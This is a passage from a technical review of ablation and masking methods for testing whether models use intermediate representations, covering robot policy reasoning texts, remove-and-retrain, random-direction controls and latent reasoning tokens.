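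The same empty PLAN caused 12 failures in 20 Goal episodes and 4 in 20 Spatial episodes. If the unfamiliar format were the only cause, we would expect a similar number of failures in both groups, whereas missing content should cause more failures in tasks that depend more on text.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compared the task definitions and found that the two suites do differ in this way. All ten Goal tasks take place in one scene, where the robot could equally well turn on the stove, open a drawer or put the bowl on a plate, so only language determines which it should do. In every Spatial task, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, and language determines only which of two identical bowls it should take.

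The content explanation thus predicts the observed pattern. If the episodes are independent, the difference between 12 and 4 failures has a p-value of about 0.02. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of subgoals, which the PLAN supplies for Goal tasks. But most Goal instructions specify a single operation, such as turning on the stove. A more important reason may be that the policy has learned to get the goal partly from the PLAN, which repeats it from the instruction.

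The Goal tasks might also be easier to disrupt in general. When Lee and colleagues replaced the recent images with copies of the latest one and left the text unchanged, success fell to 75 percent on Spatial and 45 percent on Goal, almost the same pattern as with an empty PLAN. When they reversed the order of the images, success was lower on Spatial (60 percent) than on Goal (85 percent). Goal tasks are therefore not more fragile under every disturbance, but general fragility could still explain some of the difference.

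Independent support comes from a second policy, DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new reasoning text before every ten actions. Trinh and colleagues replaced the names of objects in this text with other names, and success fell by 19.3 points on Goal tasks and 6.2 on Spatial tasks. This replacement did more damage than five other alterations, including random tokens. Random tokens are much less like normal text than a fluent sentence about the wrong object, so they should have done more damage if unfamiliarity alone caused the drop.

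### Putting the correct content back

A recovery in performance is easier to interpret than a drop because it has fewer possible causes. If supplying correct content restores performance in a run that is otherwise still damaged, the input's unfamiliarity cannot explain the improvement. Trinh and colleagues based their main experiment on this idea, using the ten Goal tasks with 600 episodes per condition.

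| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Generated normally | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

The last two conditions have the same wrong instruction and starting states. To get the correct text, the experimenters ran the policy separately on the correct instruction and the current image, kept the text and discarded the actions. Inserting this text raised success by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved. The inserted text was the only input that named the original goal, so the actions must depend on its content.

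The insertion also made the input abnormal by duplicating the markers before and after the reasoning text. The duplicate markers contain no information about the goal, so they cannot explain a recovery towards it, but they could explain part of a loss. The 20.8-point drop from replacing object names in the reasoning text compares inserted text with normally generated text, so the insertion itself may have caused some of the drop.

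The direct control is to reinsert the policy's own text unchanged. Trinh and colleagues did this in one state and found that the first action changed by at most 0.024, while its largest movement component was 0.092. They list repeating this over whole episodes, which would measure the effect on success, as a control still missing. They also list pairing an empty text with the wrong instruction. The 47.8-point recovery combines the benefit of supplying a correct text with that of removing a wrong one, and an empty text would separate the two.

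The recovery was also incomplete, with success still 38.0 points below the intact runs. The experimenters had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction may have influenced the actions directly, or the policy may have had trouble with two contradictory texts. The insertion may also have contributed to the gap.

### Masking a trained model or retraining without the level

Another way to deal with unfamiliar input is to train a new model without the level, so that its absence is normal. Lee and colleagues also did this, so the two methods can be compared on one design. The table gives the performance loss in percentage points. The test-time results cover only Spatial tasks, because the retrained models were also tested on those.

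| What is missing | Masked in the trained model | Absent from training onward |
|---|---|---|
| PLAN | 20 | 1.3 |
| THINK | Not tested separately | 2.2 |
| PLAN and THINK | 100 | 3.4 |
| Wrist camera | 100 | 3.5 |
| Scene camera | 0 | 9.5 |

Blacking out the wrist camera made a policy trained on both cameras fail every time, while blacking out the scene camera made no difference on Spatial tasks. But a policy trained with only the scene camera did better than one trained with only the wrist camera. Lee and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on both views learns to use the wrist camera's close-up for precise positioning, whereas a policy with only one view needs the overall layout more.

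Masking measures how much a trained model depends on the level, given everything else it has learned, while retraining measures how well a model can learn the task when the level is never available. Performance can therefore drop a lot under masking but only a little after retraining. In that case, the trained model uses the level, but a new model learns another solution without it.

| | Retraining without the level lowers performance | Retraining without the level makes no difference |
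|---|---|---|
| **Masking lowers performance** | The model uses the level, and other inputs do not fully replace it | The model uses the level, but a new model can learn to do without it |
| **Masking makes no difference** | The level helped during training, or its information matters only when another input is missing | Neither test gives evidence that the level matters |

The lower left case includes the reasoning text of Chen and colleagues. Their policies were trained with reasoning and kept most of the benefit when they acted without it. The possible causes they compare are better internal representations, a more useful order of learning, and the extra computation that reasoning provides. Only the extra computation has to disappear when the policy stops reasoning at test time.

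CoTinyVLA's masking and retraining results are not directly comparable. The masking experiments used standard LIBERO and a model trained for two passes through the data. The retrained models had only one pass and were tested on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version that varies camera angles, lighting, the robot's starting position and other conditions. The reference model for retraining succeeded on 87.6 percent of tasks, so the baselines also differ. The scene camera may simply matter more on LIBERO-Plus. Blacking out each camera in the one-pass reference model on LIBERO-Plus would show how much of the reversal comes from retraining.

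The smallest losses are also uncertain. Each retrained model was tested on 2,402 tasks. If we treat the models' results as independent, the difference between two models has a 95 percent margin of roughly 1.9 points. The 1.3-point loss without PLAN could therefore be zero, and we can't conclude that THINK matters more than PLAN. The margin also leaves out variation between training runs, because Lee and colleagues trained each version only once. Removing THINK lowered success more for unusual starting positions, from 67.1 to 58.6 percent. Standard LIBERO does not test such positions systematically, so a masking test on it could easily miss this benefit.

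### Remove and retrain

The best-known retraining test is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to compare methods that rank pixels by their importance to an image classifier. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and test images with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

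Their control, which replaced randomly chosen pixels, shows how much unfamiliar input can lower accuracy. A network with 76.68 percent accuracy on normal images fell to 0.5 percent when 90 percent of the pixels were replaced, while networks trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for the task remained, but the original network could not use it in that form.

Hooker and colleagues illustrated the difference between the two questions with a smaller experiment. They generated data with 16 input numbers, which all contained the same random noise in different amounts, but only four also contained the signal that determined the correct answer. Removing the other 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of a trained linear model, but did not affect the accuracy of models retrained without them.

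The first result can correctly show that the trained model relies on the 12 numbers, because a linear model can use them to cancel the disturbance in the other four. Hooker and colleagues regard the result as misleading because the 12 numbers contain no signal. A model trained on the four informative numbers alone learns to cancel the disturbance using just those.

ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a retrained network, which can learn to use information that the original network ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if two inputs contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that such leftover information makes good importance rankings look bad. This could help explain why many popular ranking methods scored no better than random under ROAR.

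The mask can also reveal the answer. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a bird, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the gap. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this "class information leakage" and reduces it by filling the gap with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this method relies on properties of images, so it does not carry over directly to other data. Removing a whole level from every input avoids the leak because the mask is always the same, but removing only the transcript words that receive the most attention can still cause it, because the choice of words depends on the input.

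ROAR scores can improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed importance maps in ways that could not add information about the classifier, and the scores often improved. They traced this to ROAR's tendency to give blurry masks better scores.

Brief fine-tuning is a compromise between masking and full retraining. Cai and colleagues keep the most important pixels, remove the rest and retrain only the classifier's last stage. They use a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which makes the procedure about 100 times faster than full retraining. For an intermediate level, an experimenter could similarly freeze most of the model and train a small part to adapt to the masking. If the drop in performance disappears after very little training, unfamiliar input is a likely cause. The trained part should be small,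 because a larger one may learn a new way to do the task without the masked level.

### Random directions

Detecting general damage requires a comparison with another deletion of the same size. When an experimenter deletes directions from a vector, the usual control is to delete the same number of random directions. This control comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), whose method deletes one probe direction after another until a new probe can no longer recover the property being tested. This can take dozens of deletions, so performance might drop somewhat whichever directions are deleted.

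In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues used the control on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. BERT had to choose between forms such as "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". At the subject noun, deleting 51 directions from the 768-dimensional representation after the first layer lowered accuracy by 32 points, while deleting 51 random directions had no measurable effect. At the position of the missing verb, deleting 26 directions after layer 11 lowered accuracy by 33 points, compared with 1 point for random directions.

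Lasri and colleagues also took the directions learned from verbs and deleted them from nouns, and vice versa. Neither deletion lowered performance much. This is a stricter control than deleting random directions, because the deleted directions encode grammatical number, but for a different kind of word.

Random directions can be a weak control because they usually capture little of what the model uses. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions account for an average of k/d of a vector's squared length, or 6.6 percent for 51 out of 768. The targeted directions may account for much more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its control therefore cannot show whether an effect depends on "this direction in particular" or would occur with any direction the model uses heavily.

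A better control deletes other parts that are normally about as active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compared removing 26 internal features associated with self-correction with removing each of three random sets that were active about as often and as strongly. The rate of self-correction fell from 3.8 to 2.8 percent when the targeted features were removed, but rose slightly, to 4.2 percent, when the random sets were.

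Using several random sets also matters, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results varied so much between random draws that a single draw could make a relevant feature appear irrelevant. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random deletions did more damage than the original amnesic method in two of three cases, so the drop in performance could not be attributed to losing the property. This did not happen with two more precise deletion methods.

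*Amnesic Probing* adds a second control, similar to the recovery experiment with robots. After deleting the property, the experimenter supplies it again as a separate input. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop, even if the deletion also removed other things.

### Damage to unrelated tasks

Removing selected components from a model can lower performance much more than removing random ones and still reveal little about the task being tested, because some parts of a model are important for almost every task. Li and Subramani tested this with their circuits for six tasks, using random controls with the same number and types of components. For most tasks, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the control did.

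They then removed the circuits of the other five tasks and measured the effect on the first. For task A, the *specificity gap* is

Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

where Δ(A, B) is the loss of accuracy on A after removing the circuit for B. If removing A's own circuit costs 60 points and removing the others costs 58 on average, the gap is only 2 points.

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the average gap was 0.7 points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. A circuit for addition shared many components with circuits for unrelated tasks. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks and an attention head that attended mainly to a sink token. For circuits of individual neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, so those cuts were much more specific.

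The same test works for a level. An experimenter who empties a robot's PLAN on the Goal tasks could also empty it in a scene that allows only one task, where the images already determine what to do. If success falls as much there as on the Goal tasks, general damage probably caused the drop. If it hardly falls, the policy can tolerate an empty PLAN, and missing content becomes the more likely explanation for the loss on the Goal tasks.

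## When masking changes nothing: the case of latent reasoning tokens

If accuracy stays the same when an intermediate representation is replaced with something that carries no information about the answer, the representation's content is not necessary for that accuracy. One such result is enough, even if every other replacement makes the model fail. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the experimenter has to rule out a broken input before concluding that the model needed the missing content. Much of the recent evidence comes from latent tokens, or latents, which are vectors that some models feed back to themselves as reasoning steps.

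### Why one harmless replacement is enough

Suppose a model answers 76 percent of questions correctly when left intact, 41 percent when we replace the level with zeros, and 76 percent when we replace it with content from an unrelated input. Both replacements remove the same information about the current input, so the 35-point drop with zeros must have another cause, such as zeros being abnormal input for the decoder.

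The loss due to missing content is at most the smallest loss that any uninformative replacement causes, so Li and Janson searched for the constant that causes the least loss. If even one uninformative replacement causes no loss, the decoder doesn't need the content.

This argument works only if the replacement is uninformative. Weak noise doesn't qualify, and neither do latents taken from other inputs chosen because they have the same answer. The test also needs enough inputs to rule out a loss large enough to matter, and an equivalence margin defines how large that is. The conclusion covers only the tasks tested, since latents that are useless for finding an object in a picture might still be necessary for arithmetic. It also covers only accuracy, which can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

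### Four models with visual latents

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, ran this test on four models that answer questions about images: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. Partway through an answer, each model switches from words to a short block of latents, typically 6 to 12, and then returns to words. During training, the developers push these latents towards an encoding of a helper image, usually a crop of the region that matters for the question. The training loss is

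−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | y_<t, z, x) + γ (1/K) Σ ℓ(ẑ_k, z\*_k)

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong next word. In the second, ℓ measures the distance between a generated latent, ẑ_k, and the *oracle latent*, z\*_k, which is the encoding of the helper image. γ is the weight on that distance.

In three conditions, Viveiros and colleagues replaced the generated latents with the encoding of a region from an unrelated image, random noise, or zeros. In a fourth, they skipped the latents by ending the block as soon as it began. The table shows percent accuracy on VisCoT, a set of questions with marked image regions. VisCoT was also the main source of training data for every model except ILVR. SFT is a version after supervised fine-tuning, and RL is a version after further reinforcement learning.

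| Model | Intact | Unrelated region | Noise | Zeros | Skipped | Oracle latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn SFT | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn RL | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet SFT | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 77 |
| Monet RL | 83 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 86 |

For every model, at least one uninformative replacement scores within a point of the intact run or higher. Monet SFT does slightly better with no latents at all, but replacing them with zeros lowers its score by 35 points, so the zeros must disturb the model in some way other than by removing information it needs. The experimenters needed several replacements because, with zeros alone, they might have concluded that the model needs its latents.

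Whether a replacement is harmless can depend on the task. Skipping the latents, which had been harmless on VisCoT, lowered Monet SFT's score from 70.2 percent to 33.1 percent on GQA, a set of questions that take several reasoning steps. Noise lowered it to 41.7 percent and zeros to 33.8 percent, but the model still scored 69.8 percent with latents from an unrelated region. On these questions, the model needs plausible latents in the usual place, but they can come from another image.

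ILVR scored 83.9 percent on GQA under every condition, but it produced latents for only 1.1 percent of the questions, so there was almost nothing to mask. A report of a null result should also state how often the masked representation was present.

When its latents were missing or abnormal, Monet RL sometimes described the image and stopped without giving an answer. In these cases, Viveiros and colleagues added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model finish. Without this step, they would have mistaken unfinished responses for evidence that the latents mattered.

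Viveiros and colleagues tested whether each model did significantly better with its own latents than under *every* replacement. None did, in any of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. But this is not a test of equivalence, and comparing a model with the best of four noisy scores favours a null result. The size of the test set also matters. Suppose a replacement changes whether the answer is correct for a tenth of the questions, equally often in each direction. With the 3,000 questions of VisCoT, the 90 percent interval for the change in accuracy is about ±1 point. With the 191 questions of V\*, a benchmark for finding small details in large images, it is nearly ±4 points. The VisCoT results are therefore much stronger evidence that any loss is small.

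### Oracle latents and pause tokens

Viveiros and colleagues tested whether the models gained nothing from their latents because the latents they generated were poor. They supplied the oracle latents, computed from the correct helper image, instead. On these questions, the oracle latents raised accuracy by at most 4 points over the intact run, and they did not beat the best uninformative replacement by more than 1 point in any model.

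The decoders may still be able to use latents. A crop contains only what is already in the image, so a decoder that read the crop from the latents might have gained no new information. The next step is to check whether the helper image made the task any easier.

A *pause-token baseline* tests this. It is a second model trained on the same data, with placeholder tokens in place of the latents. It has as many computation steps as the original but never receives the helper image. Viveiros and colleagues trained such a baseline for LanteRn, after removing questions that a large language model could answer without the image. The baseline scored 79 percent, the same as LanteRn with oracle latents. The crops had brought no measurable benefit, so training had put little pressure on the model to use them.

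### Positive controls

A null result is more convincing if the same test gives a clear effect when the decoder must use the intermediate representation. Viveiros and colleagues built two positive controls by retraining LanteRn. In the first, they blacked out the relevant region of the input image but left the helper image intact, so the missing detail was available only through the latents. In the second, the model saw a shape made of squares before and after a rotation and had to choose which of four candidates showed another shape rotated the same way. The helper image demonstrated the rotation. Judging by the printed sample, it showed the second shape already rotated, which is the correct answer.

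| Latents supplied | Ordinary images | Relevant region masked | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated helper image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Pause-token baseline | 79% | 59% | 34% |

Every uninformative replacement lowered accuracy in both controls. The drop was 14 to 16 points with the region masked and 56 to 61 points on the rotated shapes, where guessing gives 25 percent. Replacing the latents can therefore reveal whether a decoder needs their content, at least in a model of this design. The controls also support the explanation based on training data, since LanteRn learned to use the latents once they contained information it could not easily get from the image.

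With its own latents, however, the model scored only 33 percent on the rotated shapes, 3 points better than with latents from an unrelated helper image and 1 point worse than the pause-token baseline. With 400 test questions, neither difference is distinguishable from chance. If the experimenters had replaced only the generated latents, they would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the decoder does not use its latents. The oracle latents show that it does use them, but the model fails to generate useful ones.

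### An ignored level and an empty level

In the causal diagram, Z = g(X) and Y = f(X, Z). A decoder *ignores* the level if f(x, z) is the same for every z. The level is *empty* if g(x) is nearly the same for every x, or varies only in ways unrelated to the task. In either case, swapping the model's own latents between inputs doesn't change accuracy. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to examine how the latents depend on the input separately from how the output depends on the latents.

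*CALR* (2026) compares two models that compress written reasoning, rendered as an image, into latents. In the first, which uses continuous vectors, removing or randomising the latents lowered accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with another example's latents gave 0.42 and replacing them with a constant gave 0.43. The decoder needed normal latents in that place, but they did not have to be computed from the problem at hand. In the second, which uses discrete codes, accuracy stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 whatever replaced the codes, so the decoder did not need them to be present. Keeping the codes but removing the question from the decoder's input lowered accuracy to 0.01, so the codes were not sufficient either.

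In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both links in three visual models. For the link from input to latents, they ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks and compared each model's latents across questions. Latents at the same position were very similar even when the images and tasks were unrelated, and they became more alike as the block went on, from the second latent in LVR and by the fifth in Monet. The third model, Mirage, showed the same pattern on a path-planning task. The vectors for ordinary words and image patches varied much more.

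To test whether the answer depends on the latents, Li and colleagues replaced all of Monet's latents, on every question, with one identical vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V\* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. Most replacements also made little difference in Mirage, but a vector close to zero made one version of the model repeat itself and fail. This failure does not show that the latents' content is necessary, because other replacements also removed that content and did little harm.

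Li and colleagues also wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the image regions that Monet's latents were supposed to describe. The model answered 76.67 percent correctly when given the image, but did worse than text-only guessing when given only the latents. This suggests that the latents contain little visual detail, but 30 questions is a small sample, and latents without an image are an unusual input for Monet.

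High similarity between latents is only weak evidence that they carry no useful information, because they can share a large component and differ in a small one that the decoder can use. Viveiros and colleagues found that generated latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.98 with those for other questions. But the oracle latents for the rotated shapes had a similarity of 0.90, and the decoder still reached 86 percent accuracy with them. A better measure is whether a generated latent can be matched to its own oracle latent. On VisCoT, the correct oracle latent was among the ten most similar of 300 for at most 10 percent of the generated latents, compared with 3.3 percent by chance. On the rotated shapes, the rate was no better than chance, which is consistent with the model's failure on that task.

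A sufficiency test can also show that an intermediate representation carries almost no information about the input. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, first replaced the latents in several existing models while leaving the image available. Accuracy often barely changed, and in one model, UniVLR, it moved by at most half a point. They then retrained six such models so that the decoder could get image information only through the latents. On V\*, these models scored between 35.6 and 39.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for a model given only the question text, so the latents conveyed almost nothing about the image. Because the second test involves retraining, it shows what these designs could learn to transmit, which may differ from what the original latents contained.

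Park and colleagues also built a model, CVRR, that works under the same restriction. Its latent state starts as the question's vectors after the language model has combined them with the image, and a reused layer updates them several times while attending to the image again. CVRR scored 81.2 percent on V\*. Replacing the final state with noise or with the state for a blank image lowered accuracy to about 36 percent, the same level as with text alone. Swapping in the state from an example with a different answer lowered it to 14.0 percent, because the decoder used the wrong content.

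This is a clear positive control, but the dependence follows from the design. Park and colleagues also swapped states between two similar images with the same question, and accuracy fell from 73.3 to 26.7 percent. The two figures add up to 100, as they must if the images have opposite answers, because the decoder receives nothing else that differs between the images, so the swapped run is the same as the intact run on the other image. The informative result is that CVRR kept its accuracy with only one route open. Much of that accuracy was present before any repeated reasoning, since the initial state alone gave 75.4 percent.

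### Posterior collapse

Researchers met a similar problem years earlier in variational autoencoders. In such a model, an inference network turns an input x into a distribution q(z|x) over a latent z, and a decoder p(x|z) reconstructs the input from z. Training maximises

E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises q(z|x) for differing from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which discourages the latent from depending on the input. A decoder that writes text word by word can predict much of each sentence from the words so far. If the decoder ignores z, the inference network can remove the penalty entirely by outputting the prior for every input, an outcome called *posterior collapse*.

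*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *model collapse*, in which the decoder's output does not depend on the latent, from *inference collapse*, in which the inference network puts nothing about the input into the latent. The first corresponds to an ignored level and the second to an empty one. The paper found that the two need not occur together.

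When He and colleagues experimented on artificial sequences, the decoder began to use the latent early in training, but the inference network was slow to supply useful content. The training objective then pushed the decoder back to ignoring the latent. They largely prevented this by updating the inference network until it stopped improving before each decoder update. They needed these extra updates only at the start of training, usually for fewer than five passes through the data. Earlier remedies had weakened the decoder so that it could do less without the latent, much as Viveiros and colleagues did when they blacked out part of the image.

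In a variational autoencoder with several latent levels, the objective contains a penalty for each level, so one level can collapse while another stays in use. Good reconstructions do not show that every level contributes, so an experimenter has to mask each level separately to find out which ones the decoder uses.

The comparison with latent reasoning is limited because a variational autoencoder's objective penalises informative latents, while the visual models' training loss rewards latents that resemble the helper image. The visual models' decoders can still learn to ignore the latents, because the image makes them redundant. LVR and LanteRn also train with oracle latents as input, so a decoder can learn to use good latents and then receive poor ones at test time, as happened with the rotated shapes.

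### Logic puzzles and arithmetic

Models that reason about text with latents show a clear difference between tasks. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied two training methods, Coconut and CODI, to GPT-2 small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, always with six latents before the answer. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with latents. CODI trains a model to reason both in words and in latents, and aligns the internal vectors of the two at a key token.

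The experiments used one arithmetic dataset, GSM8k-Aug, and two logic datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A typical arithmetic problem is to work out how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. A ProsQA problem is to work out which category someone belongs to from a list of statements such as "Every wumpus is a zhorpus."

In an *early-stopping* test, the experimenter ends the latent block after 0, 1, 2 or more latents and makes the model answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recorded the point after which the answer no longer changed, as a share of the six latents. This measures agreement with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In a second test, they replaced each latent with the average latent at its position.

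| Model | Arithmetic: latents before the answer settles | Arithmetic: accuracy change with average latents | ProsQA: latents before the answer settles | ProsQA: accuracy change with average latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | −26.0 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | −31.5 | 4.0% | +0.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | 22.5% | −5.8 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| CODI, Llama | 37.7% | −25.0 | 0.7% | 0.0 |

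On ProsQA the answer was almost always settled before the first latent, and the results on PrOntoQA were similar. Replacing the latents with average ones, which carried no information about the problem, did not hurt performance, so their content was not necessary. Stopping before the first latent showed that the extra computation steps were not necessary either. By contrast, models that wrote out their reasoning needed an average of 47 to 98 percent of their steps on the logic tasks.

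This bears on a well-known suggestion by Coconut's developers that the latents carry out a breadth-first search, following several chains of statements at once. If the models search at all when they have no latents, they must do so while processing the prompt. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that latents, when present, might still perform a search. They also cite concurrent work in which models trained from scratch to use latents did search this way on ProsQA, but models fine-tuned from an existing language model did not.

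Both tests hurt performance on arithmetic. This alone does not prove that the model needs the latents' content, because an average latent may be abnormal, but other evidence also suggests that it does. Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected the latents onto the model's vocabulary and searched the most likely tokens for the steps of a correct solution, allowing numbers from the question as inputs to each step. They found a complete solution for 65 to 93 percent of correctly answered problems, compared with 2 to 8 percent when they searched for solutions to other problems. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found that a CODI model stores the two intermediate results of a three-step problem in its third and fifth latents. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, copying activations between runs confirmed that the model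 needs these results.

The latents may hold only part of a longer calculation. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary of *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a CODI model trained on a chain of simple calculations encoded the intermediate values when there were fewer than three steps. With longer chains, it left out the middle values. It performed the last step only when it produced the answer.

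*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in models trained from GPT-2 small. Removing the latents lowered Coconut's accuracy only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent on ProsQA, but from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on arithmetic. CODI's accuracy stayed at 80.0 percent on ProsQA and fell from 41.8 to 25.6 percent on arithmetic.

They also trained a pause-token version of Coconut, using the same curriculum but replacing the vectors fed back from one step to the next with learned placeholder tokens. This version scored 95.4 percent on ProsQA, close to Coconut's score, and 26.4 percent on arithmetic, about 9 points below Coconut's. Feeding vectors back therefore seems to have helped on arithmetic but hardly at all on ProsQA.

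A recovery experiment supports the same conclusion. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a different problem, then restored the latents from the original problem. On ProsQA, this did not bring back the original output. On arithmetic, restoring all the latents together brought the output closer to the original than restoring any part of the prompt did, in CODI and in two versions of Coconut. The restored latents were the only source of information about the original problem, so the output on arithmetic must depend on their content.

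### How latents can be needed and still add little

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latents. A control token selects the mode, and all three modes share the same training data. On the logic tasks, the latent mode was never more than 0.3 points better than the direct mode. Even on arithmetic, the advantage was small or absent. The table compares these models with others that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained for a single mode.

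| Arithmetic accuracy | Single-mode models: direct / latent | One model for all modes: direct / latent |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 16.8% / 33.1% | 22.4% / 22.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 16.8% / 42.2% | 27.8% / 33.7% |
| Coconut, Llama | 30.1% / 35.7% | 29.2% / 30.1% |
| CODI, Llama | 30.1% / 56.0% | 36.1% / 33.7% |

These results are compatible with the early-stopping test because the two experiments test different claims. Early stopping removes the latents from a model that has learned to do arithmetic with them. The model has had little or no training in answering without latents, so it fails. The second experiment measures how much latents help a model that has also learned to answer directly. Masking and retraining gave different results for the robot policy CoTinyVLA for the same reason.

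The arithmetic figures do not show that latents are worthless, however. In three of the four comparisons, the gap closed mainly because the latent mode got worse. For CODI with Llama, latent accuracy fell by 22.3 points while direct accuracy rose by only 6.0. Learning three modes at once may have been too much for such small models, or the training settings may not have suited the latent mode. Cywinski and colleagues trained a similar model whose latent mode outperformed its direct mode by almost 5 points.

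On ProsQA, a logic benchmark, a GPT-2 model trained only to answer directly scored 76.0 percent, and Coconut scored 98.0 percent. A model trained with Coconut for all three modes scored 94.2 percent in both the direct and latent modes. Most of Coconut's apparent advantage therefore came from training on worked solutions, which the direct-only model had never seen, and the latents provided little or no benefit at test time.

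Removing latents can also make a model solve the problem in another way. Aswal and colleagues trained a variant of Coconut on a different curriculum stage from the scheduled one 30 percent of the time. Without latents, its arithmetic accuracy rose from 30.8 to 39.1 percent, close to the 41.9 percent of a model that writes out its reasoning. Some curriculum stages include written steps, so this variant may have written out the solution when it had no latents. If so, the test compared latents with written reasoning, and its result is weak evidence about whether the latents were useless. Checking the length of the output would reveal such a switch.

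### Stable accuracy and changing answers

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*Do Latent Tokens Think?*, 2025) trained four larger language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to use Coconut latents. They swapped the latents between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For comparison, they did the same with written reasoning.

| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after the swap | Answers changed | Latents: accuracy before and after the swap | Answers changed |
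|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Swapping the written reasoning is a positive control, and its large effect shows that a swap can change answers. Accuracy hardly depended on having the latents from the correct question. But 8 to 23 percent of answers changed when the latents were swapped, so the latents may still have influenced them. About as many answers became correct as became wrong, which would happen if the latents pushed answers in directions unrelated to the question. Repeating the run with the original latents would show how many answers change without a swap.

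The choice of tasks limits the result. Zhang and colleagues trained the latents on PrOntoQA logic puzzles but tested them on general knowledge questions, for which the models had never learned to put anything useful into the latents. Viveiros and colleagues also point out this mismatch. A model trained to use latents for the kind of question being tested might respond quite differently to a swap.

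*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a contrary result. The experimenters kept only the first few latents and varied how many. The more they kept, the fewer answers changed, and they concluded that the early latents are critical for the outcome. Dropping latents also shortens the computation, so this test does not isolate the effect of their content. The stronger evidence comes from moving a whole block of latents from one problem to another. This pushed the answers towards those of the donor problem, so here the output depended on what the latents contained.

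Zeroing individual latents cannot settle the question either. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* zeroes one of six latents at a time and counts how many answers change on arithmetic and commonsense questions. If few answers change, that latent was not necessary, though the other five may have supplied the same information. If many change, the zeros may have disturbed the model, as they did with Monet SFT.

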